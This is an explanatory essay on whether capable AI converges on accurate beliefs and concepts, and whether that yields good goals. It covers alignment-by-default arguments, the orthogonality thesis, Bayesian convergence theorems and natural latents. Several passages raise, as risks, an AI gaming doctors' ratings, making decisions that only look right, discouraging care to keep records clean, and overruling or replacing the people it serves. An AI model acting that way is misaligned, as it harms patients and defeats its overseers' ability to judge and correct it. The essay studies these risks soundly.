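# Whether advanced AI will converge on true beliefs and concepts, and what that means for its goals

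## The argument from accurate beliefs to good goals

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, disagree about how far greater intelligence would achieve this by itself. A capable system has to predict the world well, so its beliefs should tend towards the truth, and its concepts should come to match the way the world is. If good and bad are among those concepts, and the system's goals refer to them, then a more intelligent system might also be morally better. Some researchers base part of their hope for safe AI on this kind of reasoning. Others hold that a system could understand human welfare perfectly and do nothing to promote it.

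Suppose a city's health service trains an AI to keep its residents healthy. In the first stage of training, the system learns to predict medical records, textbooks and ordinary writing. In the second, doctors rate its decisions, and training adjusts the system to earn better ratings.

The system's beliefs are what it takes to be true, such as that a certain patient has pneumonia. A concept is a category or variable it uses to summarise many particular facts, as "pneumonia" summarises the condition of many cells. Its ontology is the full set of things, properties and categories it uses to describe the world, such as patients, organs, microbes and drugs. Its world model is the part that predicts what will happen, including the effects of its own prescriptions. Its goal is whatever it selects its actions to bring about, which the health service wants to be people's health.

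Nobody can read an AI's ontology directly off its neural network. We usually infer other people's ontology from their answers to our questions. Del Rivo (2024) points out in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* that this works only if the other party is honest, has a language and already roughly shares our ontology. When the health service asks its system whether a patient is well, the answer might come from the system's model of the patient or from its model of what a doctor would say, and the two models will often give the same answer.

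### The five steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. A capable system must predict accurately.
2. A system that predicts accurately must have concepts that match the structure of the world.
3. Good and bad, or at least what people mean by those words, are among these concepts.
4. Training attaches the system's goals to concepts that it already has.
5. The goals therefore inherit the accuracy of the concepts.

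In the health service's case, the system has to predict which treatments will work, so it needs concepts such as infection and health. Because it already has the concept of health, the doctors' ratings direct it towards health, and its goal improves as it understands health better.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave an early and detailed version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020), which asks whether ordinary training methods might produce an aligned system without any special effort. He starts from a difficulty with step 2. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere. But nothing in the simulation marks out which arrangements of molecules are values, just as nothing in a molecular simulation of a forest marks out the trees. A system could therefore predict people perfectly without having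 the concept of human values.

No real system has the memory or computing power to follow every molecule, so it needs concepts that summarize the world. A good summary keeps only the information that makes a difference far away. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of a wheel. An exact description of its atoms would take more than 10^26 numbers, but a handful, such as those describing its shape and rotation, are enough to predict how it will affect other things. Wentworth calls a concept of this kind a natural abstraction, meaning that the structure of the world makes it useful, so many kinds of mind should form it. As evidence, he cites neural networks that learned only to predict but still developed a simple internal marker for "tree", sometimes a single neuron, across a range of designs and datasets.

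This supports a weaker claim than step 2. A comment on *Alignment By Default* points out that the patterns a learner picks up depend on both the world and the learner's inductive bias (its built-in tendency to learn some patterns over others), and that concepts can be more or less natural. People can form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", but they never have a use for it. A later mathematical version of the idea, the natural latent, gives conditions under which two minds must share a concept.

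For step 3, Wentworth compares values with the branching patterns of trees. "Human" is a natural abstraction, like "tree", and values are part of the information in the concept "human".

Step 4 is riskier. Doctors' ratings are only a proxy for health. They contain mistakes, fashions and blind spots, so a system that modelled the rating process itself would earn better ratings than one that aimed at health. Wentworth hopes the ratings are too noisy for the system to learn that process. The system already has a concept from the first stage that fits the ratings fairly well, and reusing it is the easy way to score well. The data would have to be good enough to identify the right concept but too poor to reveal the doctors' habits, and he concedes that there may be no such data.

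*Magical Categories*, an essay on how machines learn categories from examples, gives a more general reason for doubt. It argues that any realistic set of labelled cases fits a vast number of concepts, and that the learner's inductive bias decides among them. For example, the patients the doctors marked as well may all have been healthy, but they may also all have been people a doctor would call healthy, or people who never came back to complain.

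Step 5 depends on how the goal is attached to the concept. If the goal refers to the system's current best concept of health, then learning that a symptomless infection does lasting damage will change what the system tries to prevent. If training instead tied the goal to a copy of the concept as it was at the time, learning more will not change the goal. A large enough revision could remove the concept from the world model, which alignment researchers call an ontological crisis.

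### Wentworth's estimates

Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. If they did, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that further training would align them. The product is 7 to 14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10% for alignment by default in the short term. He guessed that the long-term chance was perhaps half that, because the first aligned system would also have to align its successors. Most of his pessimism is therefore about step 4, and he thought the most likely failure was that training would shape a system to look as if it worked.

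The post applies the 70% to human values, but Wentworth later explained that he had meant the inputs to human values, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. The figure covered both that claim and the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was much less confident about values themselves, because they differ between cultures far more than views on what counts as a tree. These are all one researcher's guesses, not based on any measurement, and he made the first one two years before ChatGPT appeared.

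The correction weakens step 3 considerably. The health service's system would very probably share our concepts of patient, pain and death, but that would not imply that it shared anyone's view of how much pain an extra month of life is worth.

Wentworth (2024) also considers what happens if step 2 fails. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he puts the probability that advanced systems will have fundamentally alien ontologies, at least where it matters, at perhaps 10 to 20%. He argues that an instruction to keep people healthy might then have no faithful translation into the system's own terms, and a system that cared about "humans" in its own sense of the word could replace us with something that takes fewer resources to keep.

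He attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment. Yudkowsky's reply is more qualified. He expects a fair overlap on purely predictive concepts, such as the electron, but much less on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the makeup of the mind that uses them. He counts human values among the reflective concepts. On this view, the health system would share our concept of a bacterium but might not share our concept of "a side effect one can live with". Yudkowsky also doubts that current training can reliably point a system at any chosen concept, however well the system represents it, and he suspects that this doubt accounts for more of the disagreement.

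### Having the concept and acting on it

The argument can conflate three things: having a concept of good, having the right concept of good, and being motivated by it. An insurer could train a model as powerful as a health service's to forecast illness, then use it to refuse cover to people who are about to fall ill. The model would have a concept of health, perhaps a more accurate one than any doctor's. But the goal would still be the insurer's profit, and a better understanding of health would only help the insurer identify more accurately whom to refuse.

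A system could also have the wrong concept. For example, it might sort patients by whether their files contain an open diagnosis, which matches health well enough in ordinary times but stops matching it as soon as clinics stop testing.

Learning corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad goals. If an AI health system believes that antibiotics cure influenza, its forecasts will keep failing and training will push the belief out. But if its goal is to keep diagnoses off its records, that goal need not make any forecast fail. The system can correctly predict that discouraging people from seeing a doctor will reduce the number of diagnoses, and then discourage them.

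Optimists can fairly reply that the second stage of training penalises bad conduct just as the first penalises bad predictions, and that the corrections become finer as the large errors disappear. A system that discouraged visits would get lower ratings. But the doctors can only penalise conduct they recognise as bad. Ratings select for decisions that look right to the raters, and a system that aims for high ratings will make such decisions as readily as one that aims for health.

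Even if step 4 fails as a forecast, the earlier steps would still be useful. AISafety.info notes that if advanced systems use roughly human concepts, researchers might be able to find the one they want inside the system and deliberately build a goal from it. Wentworth mentions the same route but cautions that we do not know what kind of object we would be looking for, and might not recognise a representation of human values if we found it.

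### What people call good and what is good

A system can be right about what people call good without being right about what is good. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines the ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* imagines people in the 1800s aligning a superintelligence to their values, and finds that it would permit slavery. Whether that would count as success depends on whether the system was supposed to track what people called good or what is good.

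A system trained on the judgement of physicians in 1800 would have learned that bloodletting restores health. Testing its predictions can correct that error, because patients it expected to recover would die. But accurate predictions cannot settle whether two years without pain are better than five with it. Two systems could agree on every forecast and still rank those outcomes differently.

A commenter on *Alignment By Default* draws a similar distinction. If "human values" means values as people use the term, step 3 hardly needs natural abstractions, since any system that learns from human language will learn how people use the words. The commenter calls values in this sense a mess of contradictions that nobody should want a powerful system to maximise. If the phrase means what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, the commenter could not recognise it from ten examples.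 On the first reading, step 3 is nearly certain, but the conclusion is worth less because the goals inherit only accuracy about how people talk. On the second, step 5 would deliver something valuable, but step 3 is open to serious doubt.

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, similarly divide the alignment problem into the normative question of which values an AI should have and the technical question of how to make it act on them. They note that "human values" is a flexible term whose meaning writers often leave to intuition. The choice matters for moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that, if they are right, an AI that followed the moral truth would probably conflict with what people want, because many people are likely to be wrong about morality.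 All five steps could then succeed and the health service could still end up with a system that overrules it.

### The orthogonality thesis

The main opposing view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he defends in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. On this view, a superhumanly intelligent system could have no purpose except to count the grains of sand on a particular island.

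Given that definition, Bostrom can accept steps 1 and 2, including the claim that the health system's picture of disease will become very accurate. But he denies that this accuracy determines the system's goals, so he rejects step 4 if it is read as a law about intelligent minds in general.

Bostrom draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good, cannot produce action without some desire. But the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong and certain beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent could still have a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. He treats moral facts the same way. Even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. This reply also applies to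 step 3, since it allows for a mind that predicts everything it needs to but never forms the right concept of good.

Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational. His argument requires only that the man may be very good at getting what he wants. Similarly, a health system could prevent every illness except those due to begin on a Tuesday without having any false beliefs about medicine.

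How much this damages the argument depends on how much the argument claims. Bostrom says his thesis concerns logical possibility and does not show that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people concerned about AI for moving from "unfriendly AI is possible" to "unfriendly AI is likely", and sometimes to "certain". If step 4 is only a forecast of what certain training methods tend to produce, the orthogonality thesis does not contradict it.

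*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* takes this argument further. It grants that everyone can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but asks whether an agent would realise, while becoming vastly more intelligent than any human, that some things are not worth doing. It adds that developers cannot write values directly into an AI, so we should not assume the AI would have a built-in desire that no amount of insight could change. This is a reason to doubt that strange goals would survive, but the essay does not explain how insight becomes a motive, which is the step Bostrom disputes.

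The extreme opposite of orthogonality is the claim that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence rises. Jessica Taylor formulates this claim in *The Obliqueness Thesis* and rejects it because standard theories of ideal rationality don't specify the agent's utility function, the rule that scores each state of the world by how much the agent wants it. She thinks that goals are neither independent of intelligence nor fixed by it.

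More recent defenders of step 4 base their case on how developers train the system. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (Vals and davidad), the researcher davidad concedes that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games from scratch, shows how to build an amoral optimiser. He argues that language models differ because they absorb human literature before anyone trains them towards a goal, so they already have a fairly good idea of what it means to be good when that training begins. In a separate exchange, *Dialogue*, davidad and Alfour discuss whether current models really have grasped the concept of goodness. Alfour answers that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered any such concept.

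## Proofs about beliefs: when learners come to agree with each other and with the world

The argument's first two steps are that a capable system must predict accurately, and that accurate prediction requires concepts that match the world. Several theorems come close to these claims, but all of them concern idealised learners. In the simplest case, two such learners watch a coin being tossed.

### Two learners and a coin

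Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Before seeing any flips, a sceptic gives the 60% hypothesis a probability of 0.1, called a prior probability, and a believer gives it 0.9. Both are Bayesians, meaning that they revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. They multiply the odds between two hypotheses by how many times as probable the evidence is under the first as under the second.

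They flip the coin 100 times and see 60 heads. Each head is 1.5 times as probable under the 60% hypothesis, and each tail is 1.5 times as probable under the 40% hypothesis. The 40 tails cancel 40 of the heads, and the remaining 20 heads favour 60% by a factor of 1.5^20, or about 3,325. The sceptic started at 9 to 1 against and is now at about 369 to 1 in favour, a probability of 0.997. The believer is above 0.9999. Their probabilities were 0.8 apart and are now less than 0.003 apart. Their odds still differ by the original factor of 81, but this hardly matters once both are nearly certain.

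Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, asks what happens if the learners must also work out from the flips whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Suppose the sceptic thinks a 60% coin is four times as likely to be a nickel as a quarter, and the believer thinks the reverse. A 60% nickel and a 60% quarter give every sequence of flips the same probability, so no flip changes the odds between them. After 100 flips, the sceptic gives the nickel a probability of about 0.8 and the believer gives it 0.2, and more flips would not bring them closer.

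### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that agreement of the first kind is quite general. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, set out the theorem as follows. Two Bayesians give probabilities P1 and P2 to everything that could happen in an endless sequence of observations, and they agree about which events have probability zero. After n shared observations, let d(n) be the largest gap between their probabilities for any event E:

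d(n) = sup over E of |P1(E | first n observations) − P2(E | first n observations)|

Then d(n) shrinks to zero with probability 1, according to both learners.

The condition that neither learner rules out what the other allows is stricter than it looks. Someone certain that a coin's bias is 60% and someone certain that it is 40% both allow every finite run of flips. But the first is sure that the long-run frequency of heads will be 60%, the second is sure that it won't be, and no evidence will change either one's mind. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary for merging in this strong sense. Learners can still agree in a weaker sense without it. A learner who spreads probability evenly over every possible bias gives zero probability to a bias of exactly 60%, so they never fully merge with someone certain of 60%. If the bias really is 60%, though,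 their forecasts of the next flip still converge.

The theorem can also show when a learner comes to agree with the world. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies it to a Bayesian who gives some positive weight to the process that actually generates the observations, and whose forecasts then merge with the true probabilities. Without some such assumption about the world, the theorem is only about what a Bayesian believes, a point *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) makes about the usual Bayesian reading.

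The coin example shows what can happen when learners haven't considered the truth. Suppose the coin is actually fair, which neither learner considered. The evidence will swing back and forth without limit. Although both learners were sure they would settle on the truth, each will alternate forever between being almost certain of 60% and almost certain of 40%.

Even when the condition holds, the theorem covers only predictions, not explanations. The events E all belong to the stream of observations, so they don't include "the coin is a nickel." Two medical systems could come to agree about every future test result while attributing the results to different diseases.

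### Solomonoff induction

Merging requires the learner to have given the truth some weight in advance. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that gives some weight to every process a computer could simulate. Its prior for each process is roughly 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the process's probabilities, so simpler processes get more weight.

This learner has an error bound, which the merging theorem does not provide. For a sequence of yes-or-no observations, take the squared difference between the learner's forecast and the true probability at each step, and sum these over the infinite sequence. The expected total is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 347 for a process with a 1,000-bit program (K = 1,000). On average, then, fewer than 35,000 forecasts will miss the true probability by more than 0.1, however long the sequence. The bound follows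 from a more general one, ½ ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight on the truth. If the coin's bias is 60%, the sceptic's w is 0.1, so the sceptic's expected total is at most about 1.15.

This is the strongest formal support for step 1, but no computer can run Solomonoff's learner, because calculating its forecasts exactly would require solving the halting problem (deciding which programs ever finish). The bound also doesn't specify when errors will occur, so the learner could still get a rare kind of event wrong after millions of good forecasts. When two programs make the same predictions, the learner always gives more weight to the shorter one. Which one is shorter can depend on the programming language, so the explanation with the most weight partly reflects a choice someone made before the learner saw any data.

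### Belot's objection

Belot's "Bayesian Orgulity", whose title uses an old word for pride, mainly argues that Bayesians are required to be too sure of themselves, because they must be certain of reaching the truth even on problems where failure is the typical outcome.

Belot imagines a learner who sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it eventually becomes constant. Any finite beginning is compatible with either answer. Call a learner open-minded if, whatever the data so far, some continuation would bring its probability for "yes" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. An adversary can then raise that probability to at least one half, for example with a run of 1s, lower it again with mixed digits, and repeat this forever, so that the learner never settles on an answer. Belot proves that the strings that prevent the learner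 from settling are typical in a topological sense, meaning that the remaining strings form a negligible ("meagre") set. Yet the learner has to assign probability zero to the set of all strings on which it fails.

Cisewski and colleagues reply that this standard counts far too much as atypical, including sequences of coin flips in which the proportion of heads settles down. A learner who gave every meagre set probability zero would be certain that the proportion will swing between nearly 0% and nearly 100% forever, and no evidence could change that. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that Belot does not endorse conditions this strong and that his argument has a more compelling version.

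Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, offers another response, which is that the argument does not apply to Bayesians who reject countable additivity. This is the rule that the probability that some event in an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians who reject the rule can doubt that their opinions will converge. Cisewski and colleagues show that this humility can prevent learning. They describe a learner who expects any finite run of flips to look like a fair coin's but is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be 10% or 90%. This learner starts at even odds between the two and stays there however the flips land.

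Belot also reports a result by the statistician David Freedman that is less contrived than the question about endless strings. When each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a die, a Bayesian who spreads some probability over every region of hypotheses will find the true chances. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, most such priors fail for most hypotheses. Some give weight to every neighbourhood of the truth and still make the learner confident of a particular falsehood. Good priors exist for these problems, but spreading probability over every region does not guarantee a good prior. An AI that models medicine probably faces something closer to the second kind of problem, so its convergence on the truth would depend on its inductive bias as well as on the amount of data.

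### Why capable agents need a world model

A separate group of theorems starts from good performance and works out what an agent must have learned. Their precursor is the "good regulator theorem" of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970). As Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, it shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and that response could be the same in every state. This is much weaker than what people often cite the theorem as proving, which is that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it.

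Richens and Everitt's own theorem concerns agents that cope with change. The agent makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not affect the facts its payoff depends on. Someone intervenes on the environment, for example by curing some of the patients, and tells the agent what has changed. Regret is how far the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible one. They assume that regret stays below δ for every "local" intervention, which changes a variable without reference to the others, and for every random mixture of these. They also assume that the best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.

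For almost all such environments, an observer can then use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The model is exact if δ is zero, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The model may miss weak causal links.

The proof works by finding the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor's payoffs make it worth flagging a patient as infected whenever the chance of infection is above 20%. We tell her that a random share of the patients on her ward have had any infection cleared, and we gradually raise that share. If she stops flagging patients when the share reaches half, she is acting as if half the ward's usual infection rate is 20%, which makes the usual rate 40%. Richens and Everitt show that enough questions of this kind also recover the causal relations among variables, including variables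 the agent never observes.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe every state and get from any state to any other, and that transition probabilities don't change over time. For every goal made of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable.

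Suppose a hospital robot presses a lift button, and the lift comes with probability p. We give the robot a choice of two goals. It can turn left and then press the button on 100 occasions with at most r successes, or turn right and do the same with more than r successes. It can't influence the lift, so a competent robot picks the more probable result. As we raise r from zero, it will at first turn right and later switch to turning left. If it switches at about 70, p must be about 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment, without any need to look inside the robot. The error is bounded by:

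|estimate − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with probability p = 0.7, goals of up to 101 subgoals and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.065. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, this bound rises to 0.092, so even an agent that often fails at long tasks must know a good deal about its world. The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. For p = 0.001, it is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. A hospital robot could therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand fault as impossible and still meet the conditions of the theorem, even though such faults might matter most there.

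The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents. If every goal has to be achieved by the very next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the two best actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer useful limits on the environment's probabilities from the behaviour of an optimal agent of this kind, so such an agent doesn't need a world model, though it may have one.

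Their procedure seems to work even when agents are less competent than the proof assumes. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing, but the procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, although the environment was tiny.

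Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that agents perform well on average, and proves that those with incomplete observations need a form of memory that works like beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could choose left or right by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

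Cifuentes also finds that the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the real states, so choosing well between goals requires knowing the real probabilities, although the agent may achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. A health system whose goal was clean records might need to know only about the records, not the patients.

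### Fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has long argued that evolution shaped perception to be useful rather than accurate. Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, give this claim a mathematical form. In their model, two kinds of organism compete by choosing between territories based on what they sense. "Truth" estimates the most probable state of each territory and picks the one whose most probable state has the higher payoff. "Fitness-only" picks the territory with the higher expected payoff without estimating its state.

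Suppose territory A has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth nothing, while B has a 60% chance of being worth 8 and a 40% chance of being worth 9. Truth compares the most likely values, 10 and 8, and goes to A. Fitness-only compares the average values, 6 and 8.4, and goes to B. According to the theorem, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the chance that this kind of advantage drives Truth to extinction is at least (N − 3)/(N − 1), where N is the number of distinct sensations the organism can have. With 100 sensations, this lower bound is about 98%.

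The Truth strategy loses in the theorem because it uses accurate beliefs crudely, discarding everything except its single best guess. A learner that kept its full set of probabilities and averaged the payoffs over them would also go to B, and would match Fitness-only everywhere.

The theorem also considers only one payoff function at a time, and its critics have focused on this. Berke and colleagues (2022) simulated the evolution of perceptual systems that had to serve several independent goals, such as judging a stick both as firewood and as a weapon. As the number of goals rose, the fittest systems became more accurate. Martínez (2019) argues that Hoffman's reasoning works only for organisms that respond to a single cue, because an organism that combines several sources of information to find out what is useful must first form a picture of the objective facts.

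These replies reconcile the theorem with the results on world models. An agent with one fixed payoff can do very well with a summary of which actions have high payoffs, while an agent that must handle many goals or many changes needs a model of how its world works. For AI, Hoffman's warning therefore applies mainly to narrow systems, and to the parts of a general system's world that its training never required it to treat in more than one way.

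### From idealised learners to trained networks

A trained neural network is not a Bayesian with an explicit prior. Nobody can list the hypotheses it rules out, so nobody can check whether it meets the condition for merging. There is also no value of K or w to put into Solomonoff's bound. These theorems make convergence on shared predictions unsurprising when it happens, but they can't guarantee it for a particular network.

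The world-model theorems transfer better because they assume nothing about design or training, so their conclusion holds for any network that meets the performance condition. That condition is hard to establish because it covers far more goals than anyone could test. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that agents competent at everything are generically unattainable in a world much larger than they are, and that a real agent needs an accurate model only of the transitions that matter for what it does well. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier proofs recover the model from an agent that is told its task or environment. An agent that has to infer these from experience must store that information in memory, and proving this requires a different argument.

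Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network has an internal part that resembles a map of its world. An agent also needs more than good predictions to act. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, notes that a system trained only to watch can learn which events go together without learning what would happen if it acted differently. A model trained on medical records might correctly predict that patients on a certain drug tend to die, but be wrong about whether stopping the drug would save them.

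None of these proofs constrains an agent's goals. The agent in the 2025 theorem pursues whatever goal it is given as input, so the theorem is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

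## Proofs about concepts: when two minds must share them

Two minds that agree on every prediction may still have different explanations for what they see, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine discussed in 1975. They may not even have the same concepts. Suppose one medical system predicts the results of two blood tests by assuming that some patients have diabetes, which raises both readings. A second system has no concept of diabetes and predicts the second reading directly from the first. With suitable numbers, the two systems will make identical predictions.

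The argument's second step, from accurate predictions to matching concepts, therefore needs further support, and everyday experience suggests that there is some. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the words. Wentworth and Lorell then prove under what conditions one mind can be sure that its concept is expressible in another's.

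### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two Bayesians, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X1 and X2, such as two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed container. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, Λ, a quantity they infer but do not observe. Their latent variables may be completely different.

The theorem makes two assumptions about both models. They must agree on the observables, meaning that they give the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2. And each latent must mediate between the two parts, meaning that it explains all the dependence between them. Once we know the latent, learning X1 tells us nothing more about X2:

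P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

A further condition, redundancy, applies only to Alice's latent. It must be possible to work out its value from either part alone:

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The temperature of the gas closely approximates a natural latent. Measuring either chunk gives almost the same temperature. And because molecular motion is chaotic, once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the exact state of the other.

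Suppose that Bob has never heard of temperature but has some latent that mediates between the chunks. Once we fix the value of his latent, the chunks are independent. We can still compute the temperature from either chunk, and the two answers must match. Two independent quantities can match every time only if neither varies, so only one temperature is compatible with that value of Bob's latent. His latent therefore determines the temperature, whatever else it contains.

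Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Bob could use X1 itself, because once you know X1, you can learn nothing more from it about X2. (The system that had no concept of diabetes did this with the first blood test.) So Alice's latent must be computable from X1. Bob could also have used X2, so her latent must be computable from X2 as well, which is the redundancy condition. Under these assumptions, only natural latents guarantee translation.

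If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same two parts, each latent determines the other, so they share a concept even if they call it by different names. Likewise, a new scientific theory can express any concept that was a natural latent over two parts in an old theory, as long as the new theory makes the same predictions about those parts and explains the dependence between them.

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorems allow for error, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. The outcome of a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, and an outcome known in advance has none. In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

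The two medians will usually agree. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, and most of that comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair. In general, the uncertainty left after learning the mediator is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. The bias mediates between the batches perfectly, so the mediation error is zero, and knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

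This translation works in only one direction. Coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time will almost always have the same median, so a mind that tracked only medians could not recover the bias. The median isn't a natural latent because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. After 900 heads in the first batch, we should expect about 900 in the second, but we couldn't predict that from the median alone.

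### When there is no natural latent

For an exact natural latent to exist, we must be able to compute some quantity from either part alone and always get the same answer, and the parts must be independent given that quantity. Many pairs of observations have no such quantity.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with even odds between the two, and we flip it twice. The flips match 82% of the time, so they are dependent. But all four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so any quantity that we could compute from either flip alone, always with the same result from both, must be a constant. A constant can't explain why the flips tend to match, so there is no exact natural latent. Alice might use the coin's bias as her latent while Bob uses the first flip, which identifies the bias only 90% of the time.

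If we compare two batches of 500 flips instead, we can identify the coin almost with certainty from either one, so "which coin it is" becomes a natural latent for practical purposes. Wentworth and Lorell similarly note that, for a die of unknown bias, treating each roll as a separate part gives much worse error bounds than dividing the rolls into two halves. Whether a concept qualifies as a natural latent therefore depends partly on how we divide the evidence.

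### Could "healthy" and "good" qualify?

Suppose the health service's AI has two sources of evidence about each patient, a set of blood tests and a diary the patient keeps for the following month. For "healthy" to be redundant, the AI would have to be able to tell from either source alone whether the patient is healthy. A symptomless infection may show up only in the blood, and depression only in the diary, so many borderline patients would not meet this requirement. A dying patient usually would, because both sources would make the patient's condition obvious.

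"Healthy" does worse on mediation. Even if we know that a patient is unhealthy, we should expect different diary entries if blood tests indicate an overactive thyroid than if they indicate anaemia. A full list of the patient's conditions would explain more of the dependence than the yes-or-no concept does, but it would do worse on redundancy, because the diary could not reveal everything on the list.

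Redundancy is enough for translation in one direction. Bob's latents determine any quantity that we can read from each part, as they did with Carol's median, even if that quantity explains little by itself. An AI whose concepts account for the link between blood tests and diaries must therefore have enough information to identify dying patients. The theorem gives no such guarantee for borderline patients, who are the ones doctors argue about.

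"Good" can mean what people call good. To test that meaning, we could split a large collection of moral judgements randomly in half. Either half would show that people condemn torturing someone for fun, so that verdict is redundant. But the halves might well differ on whether two years without pain are better than five with it. Mediation fails too, because people who agree that an act is wrong still share religions and reasons that make their other answers similar. If we split the judgements by century instead, the verdict on slavery would no longer be redundant.

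If "good" means what really is good, whatever people think, then whether the theorem covers it depends on what kind of fact goodness is. A moral fact that made no observable difference would not affect either half of the evidence, so it would fail the redundancy condition. If being bad just consists in something like suffering, badness might meet the theorem's conditions. But then the theorem would show only that accurate minds share the concept of suffering, and they could still disagree about whether suffering is bad.

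These results matter for goals even if "good" doesn't translate. *Convergence of abstractions*, a short page on this line of research, notes that human values are stated in human concepts, so an AI that optimised for our values would probably need precise enough versions of the same concepts. For example, an AI can share the goal of preventing suffering only if "suffering" translates into its concepts, and the theorem gives some reason to expect that clear cases of suffering will.

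### The natural abstraction hypothesis and its critics

The natural latent theorems belong to a larger research programme on the natural abstraction hypothesis, and people use that name for several different claims. Erik, Leon and Lawrence, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), separate nine of them. The background claim is that our universe allows good summaries at all, which hardly anyone disputes. Four more concern minds:

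- Most minds draw their concepts from the same small stock of information.
- This stock divides into roughly discrete concepts. For a spinning gear, these would include its speed and its temperature, but not arbitrary blends of the two.
- Any general-purpose mind can learn all of these concepts.
- Humans and machine-learning models both use them.

The remaining four are mathematical or physical. The first is that natural abstractions depend only on information that many parts of a system carry redundantly. The second is that we can define such information precisely. The third is that most information isn't redundant, and the fourth is that this is because noise and chaos destroy most information as it travels.

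Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, if the first were true and the third false, an advanced AI might use natural concepts that we could never learn. Even if all nine were true, a larger mind might track things in more detail than a person could follow.

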